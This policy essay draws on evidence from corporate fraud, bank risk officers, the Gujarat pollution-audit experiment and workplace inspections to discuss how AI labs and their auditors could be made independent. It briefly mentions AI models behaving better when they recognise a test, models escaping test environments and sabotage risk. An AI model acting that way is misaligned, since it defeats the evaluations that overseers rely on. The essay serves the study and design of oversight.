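A director can meet the formal tests of independence and still owe their appointment to the chief executive. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, measured this by counting how many directors and senior executives had joined under the current chief executive. Long (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, gives the figures from the paper's published version, which covered 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006. A company where all the directors had joined under the chief executive was 19% more likely to commit fraud than one where none had, and 14% less likely to be caught. If the usual rate of fraud is 10% a year, as Dyck and his colleagues estimated, a 19% increase would raise it to about 12%.

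Successful chief executives stay longer and so appoint more directors, which could distort the comparison. Khanna and colleagues therefore also tested the result using the deaths of executives and directors, which create vacancies for reasons unrelated to the company's honesty, and it held. An independent audit committee was the only one of the usual safeguards that seemed to offset the effect. But both figures depend on a statistical estimate of undetected fraud.

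The effect of social ties is less clear. Khanna and colleagues found mostly insignificant effects for shared schools, clubs and former employers. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Kedia and Prabhala, 2010), which covers cases the SEC brought between 2000 and 2006, found that fraud was less likely where the chief executive and directors had once worked together, and more likely where they shared a background outside work, such as a university. Having worked together may reduce fraud because former colleagues know each other's weaknesses.

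All of OpenAI's directors except Altman and Adam D'Angelo joined as part of the 2023 deal that returned Altman to his job, or after it. Its board therefore looks close to the risky end of this measure. Anthropic's does too, since Dario Amodei has been chief executive from the start, so every director must have joined during his tenure. But the measure is a proxy for who chose the directors, and an outside trust elects most of Anthropic's. If the trustees choose independently, the figures on fraud should not apply to the directors they elect.

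Keeping chief executives off the nominating committee may not stop them from influencing who joins the board. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors, and more with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. American rules later barred chief executives from these committees at most listed companies. Yet in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, Bedford (2023) found signs that powerful chief executives still influence which financial experts join the audit committee, partly through friendships with the people who nominate those experts. Anthropic's nominating committee includes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister.

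### Risk officers at banks

Directors meet only occasionally, so banks also employ chief risk officers, senior managers who watch for dangerous loans and trades and can object to them. The 2008 financial crisis tested how well this worked. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, near-final version 2012, published 2013) scored American banking groups on how strong and independent their risk managers were.

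The score depended on whether a bank had a risk officer and on that officer's standing. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a top executive, was among its best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had members with banking experience.

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. They also had lower "tail risk", a measure of how far a bank's shares fall on its worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

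Cautious banks may simply prefer both strong risk officers and safe loans. In an earlier draft covering the 74 largest listed groups, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences in caution. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's risks affect how it organises its risk managers. But a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and cut risky lending at the same time could still produce the same pattern.

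Tail risk measures losses to the bank's own shareholders, who had good reason to want to avoid them. A lab's risk officer would often be protecting people outside the company, and might get less support. The banks' experience suggests giving the job to someone senior enough to argue with the chief executive. A safety officer three levels below the chief executive, with a modest salary and no seat at important meetings, would have scored badly at a bank.

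### Share options, injuries and unsafe products

Executives' pay may also affect how many safety problems a company has. In 2015, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found that, among companies whose products the US Food and Drug Administration regulates, those that paid their chief executives more in stock options had more product-safety problems. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job for a long time.

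Options reward risk because they pay when the share price rises but cost their owner nothing extra when it falls. If an executive can buy shares at $100 and a hurried launch is equally likely to move the price to $150 or $50, shareholders expect to gain nothing, but the executive expects to gain $25 a share. Still, boards may give the most options to executives of fast-growing companies, which launch more new products and would have more problems however they paid their managers.

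Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher workplace injury rates than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Those companies also gave employees more work and cut spending that managers could postpone, which may include maintenance and training.

Pressure to meet forecasts is a more convincing explanation than a busy year, which could raise both profits and injuries but should also have raised injuries at the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably. Companies under such pressure may still differ from the rest in other ways. Anthropic now has public shareholders and will face such forecasts. A planned release date could create similar pressure inside any lab.

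Owning shares does not always make people careless. An outside director with a large stake has a good reason to stop managers from cheating shareholders. In Beasley's sample, outside directors owned an average of 12.0% of the shares at the honest companies and 5.4% at the fraud companies. Managers on the board owned less at the honest companies (21.3%) than at the fraud companies (30.3%).

That reason is weaker when the harm would mostly affect people outside the company, so the research on products and injuries is a better guide to the labs than Beasley's figures on share ownership.

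None of these studies compared directors on fixed pay with directors paid in shares, so the case for fixed pay on a safety committee rests on reasoning about incentives and on indirect evidence. Agents paid a flat fee in the valuation experiments were still biased. A lab should probably pay its safety directors and risk officers in cash, and pay them well because standing mattered at the banks, but it shouldn't expect this to make them impartial.

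### What the labs have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the companies' scores for the features discussed above and for risk governance as a whole.

| Company | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | All risk governance |
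|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 12% |

The median risk governance score among all 12 companies was 20%. A company that copied the group's best policy on each point would have scored 75%, so a lack of examples to follow doesn't explain the low scores.

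The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Meta scores 0% for internal audit because its AI safety policy gives internal auditors no role, though it probably has them, since they are standard at listed companies. Anthropic's 25% for a board committee is out of date, because its board now has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's 90% reflects the strong formal powers of its Safety and Security Committee, but how the committee uses them is mostly secret.

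Some policies have changed since Stelling and colleagues began their work. Google DeepMind's earlier policy named three internal councils that would review safety decisions, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". In the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally but explained the change at length. OpenAI's scores probably still match its written policy, since it had not updated its Preparedness Framework by September 2026.

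Anthropic earned the only high score for a risk officer, but the role is not fully independent. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and also oversees compliance with the company's safety policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge them. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder has the standing to argue with the chief executive, but is also among those with the most to gain from a release.

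OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group. The group scored 90% as a source of advice but only 50% as a check on management, because the company's leaders can make decisions without it.

### What an internal auditor could check

FTX had no internal auditors answering to its board, and weak internal audit seems to be common where there is fraud. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2000), a study of accounting fraud in three industries, found that the fraud companies had less independent boards and audit committees, and less support from internal auditors, than was normal in their industries. As with Beasley's figures, dishonest managers may have kept their auditors few and weak on purpose. In 2002, internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, found billions of dollars of everyday costs that managers had recorded as investments. The chief financial officer asked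 Cooper to delay the audit, but she was able to take the matter to the board's audit committee.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three things such auditors could examine at a lab:

- The model, for example whether tests for dangerous abilities measure what they are supposed to.
- The systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
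- The company's decisions, including who can approve a release and whether warnings reach the board.

Checks on a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. Checks on systems and decisions last longer and cost less, and they could have caught two problems at OpenAI in 2026. An auditor with no special knowledge of AI could have found that the software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on every test. Another simple check would have shown that OpenAI designated Astra "critical" before updating its framework.

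Auditors would have to work fast. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They suggest mixing regular audits with quick reviews and, for some controls, continuous checks. They also favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, which would let a lab get expert help while limiting who sees its most sensitive secrets.

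The auditors' access matters as much as their schedule. Organisation charts and written policies show only how a lab is supposed to work, so auditors need staff interviews, incident records and system logs to find out what people actually did. Every extra person who can see that material is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues propose different levels of access for different auditors, and secure rooms for the most sensitive material.

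The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires companies to assign responsibility for checking their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets them choose who does the checking. If a lab chooses internal auditors, the board's safety committee should hire them and set their pay, and only that committee should be able to dismiss them. If the auditors were paid in shares, they would have the same financial reason as everyone else at the lab to hope they find no problems.

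## Whether outside auditors and inspectors catch more

Internal auditors are employees of the company they check, even if a board committee hires them. External auditors work for an outside body, but the company usually chooses and pays that body, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. To test whether this arrangement makes auditors less honest, economists changed who hired and paid a group of real auditors.

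### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must have an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the economists ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different audit system.

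The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Other factories paid about $480 on average, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.
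3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Even if each reading has only a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked.

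Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles from their boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share to about 5%.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence for more honest reports. The size of the drop is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

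Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the new rules changed auditors' behaviour rather than just attracting more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. The changes also support one another. Without checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business. A government that copied only one of the changes might get much less benefit.

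An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, so the experiment mainly shows how to reduce deliberate dishonesty. It is weaker evidence about motivated blindness, since the agents in the valuation experiments were biased even when paid a flat fee. Repeat measurements could still help with sincere bias, because auditors would see when they had been wrong.

### Random workplace inspections

The Gujarat experiment compared two kinds of audit, while a study in California tested whether an inspection is better than none. California's workplace safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9%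 fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The study found no harm to employment, sales or credit ratings.

Because the regulator chose at random which employers to inspect, the inspections very probably caused the improvement. The large fall in costs also makes it unlikely that employers had merely stopped recording minor injuries, which cost little.

The inspectors worked for the state, so employers neither chose nor paid them. But the study can't show how much that independence mattered, because the comparison workplaces had no inspections. It also relied on injuries being common enough to count, so nobody could run the same study on AI catastrophes, though researchers could count smaller failures, such as models escaping their test environments.

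### Rating agencies and rotating auditors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and many charge the borrower for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, as we would expect if it were giving its customers favorable ratings. The gap might also arise because an agency knows its biggest customers better, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

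Another proposed remedy is to replace auditors every few years. Gujarat already barred audit firms from checking the same factory more than three years in a row, and its auditors still falsified their reports. A new auditor has no friends at the company and no past approvals to defend, so rotation should interrupt the gradual slide into a cover-up that Moore and colleagues called moral seduction. But if the factory chooses the new auditor, that auditor also has reason to be lenient.

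This doesn't prove that rotation is useless, because nobody compared these factories with others that had no limit. Three former heads of the SEC supported compulsory rotation when Congress was reforming American auditing after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated industries an assignment should last more than a year. AI labs are complicated, so an auditor who is chosen by someone other than the lab and stays for several years would probably be better than a new one every year.

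### Why a model is harder to check than a chimney

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because two competent people testing the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results. Judgements about whether an AI model is safe are much harder to repeat.

Outsiders first need access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. The paper describes four levels of assurance, and the best existing work reaches only the first, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

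At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. One difficulty is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant model and training run, since auditors can't test models they don't know about.

Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the labs. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would gain work or influence if audits spread, so their enthusiasm for audits warrants a little caution. Their admissions about how far the field has to go are more convincing because they run against that interest.

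Even experts with full access may disagree about what a test shows, especially if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem because they booked their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters that day. Surprise visits solve this for factories, but a model may recognise a test from its content, whenever the test takes place. In a May 2026 post listed among its *All Governances Papers*, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argued that evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

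A second team could rerun a random 20% of an evaluator's tests. This would catch careless or dishonest work, but not a test that measures the wrong thing. Bonuses for matching the second team's results could lead evaluators to report what they expected everyone else to find rather than what they found themselves.

But some facts about a lab are almost as easy to check as a chimney's emissions. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether the monitoring software was running, or whether the lab left any failures out of its published results. The lessons from Gujarat apply well to these questions about a lab's conduct, but less well to an overall verdict that a model is safe.

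### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

METR comes close to the Gujarat model on payment but not on selection. It is funded by donations, and takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier labs. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that this gives it conflicting incentives. An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may not get access to the next model. A lab can also limit what METR studies, as OpenAI did when it asked METR to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

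Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it promises not to accept work where payment depends on the outcome. This prevents a lab from buying a particular result, but a lab that is happy with one evaluation is presumably more likely to order another.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff. It gets £66 million a year in public funding, so it doesn't depend on labs for money. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

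But labs give the institute access voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a British regulator that could demand access and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

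Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 2028, developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million must have one every year. The auditor will check whether the company has followed the state's AI safety law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.

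The company will also hire and pay the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the company, and that the fee cannot depend on the results. These rules are sensible, but the auditor will still want the company to hire it again the next year. The company must publish a redacted report and send it to the state, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026).

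California and New York don't require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but both require companies to report serious incidents. California gives large labs 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. These rules may stop a company from hiding an incident, but they do little if nobody at the company has recognised it. For example, a 72-hour deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in, because the company went public the day after it connected its agents to the attack.

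The table compares these arrangements with the conditions in Gujarat. The last two conditions already existed under the old system, and the new system relied on them.

| Condition in Gujarat | METR | UK AI Security Institute | Illinois audits | Incident reports in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not choose the checker | No | Partly: the state runs it, but labs must agree to take part | No | No: the company reports on itself |
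| The company does not pay | Mostly: it gives free access but no money | Yes | No | No |
| Someone repeats a random sample of the checks | None known | None known | None known | No |
| Accurate work earns more | None known | None known | None known | No |
| The company must allow access | No | No | Yes | No checker to admit |
| A regulator receives the findings and can punish the company | No | No | Partly: it may see only a redacted report | Partly: it depends on the company to report |

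A law could combine the British institute's independence with Illinois's access, the best of each so far, if the state assigned auditors from an approved list and paid them from a levy on the labs. Brundage and colleagues mention such a levy and payment by insurers as options, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence beyond Gujarat.

Insurers would want accurate audits because they pay for accidents. But they pay only up to the policy limit, so, like shareholders, they have less reason to worry about damage beyond what they can lose.

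### The case against compulsory audits

Critics of compulsory audits object to the cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system in Gujarat cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. Auditing a lab would cost far more than auditing a textile factory, but even a $10 million audit would cost at most 2% of the annual revenue of a company covered by the Illinois law. Delays to releases might cost more than the audit itself. The objection is stronger for small companies, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some might abandon products to avoid an audit.

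The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. The technology trade group CCIA argues that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Compulsory audits would encourage more people to train as auditors, but they could also attract firms that produce cheap, worthless reports, as competition on price did in Gujarat.

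Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to prevent this. After Enron, the United States created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad audits and fines the auditors responsible. A similar body for AI could repeat a sample of each auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Labs can reasonably worry about leaks, but evaluators can reduce this risk. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Companies also routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The risk therefore justifies strict rules about who sees what, but it's a weak reason to have no audits.

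Too much secrecy can make an evaluation useless to outsiders. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It later said that it had not audited either model, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. An auditor should at least be free to show a regulator its full findings, including any the company would prefer to redact.

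Box-ticking is the hardest problem to solve. Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a lab has kept the promises in its own safety framework, so a lab could make its audit easier to pass by promising less. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also judge companies against the industry's best practices and choose some of the tests themselves. Labs would gain less from making weak promises, but auditors would have to judge more questions on which experts disagree. An auditor who depends on the lab for next year's contract would then have more room to be lenient, so a broader audit makes it more important that someone other than the lab chooses and pays the auditor.
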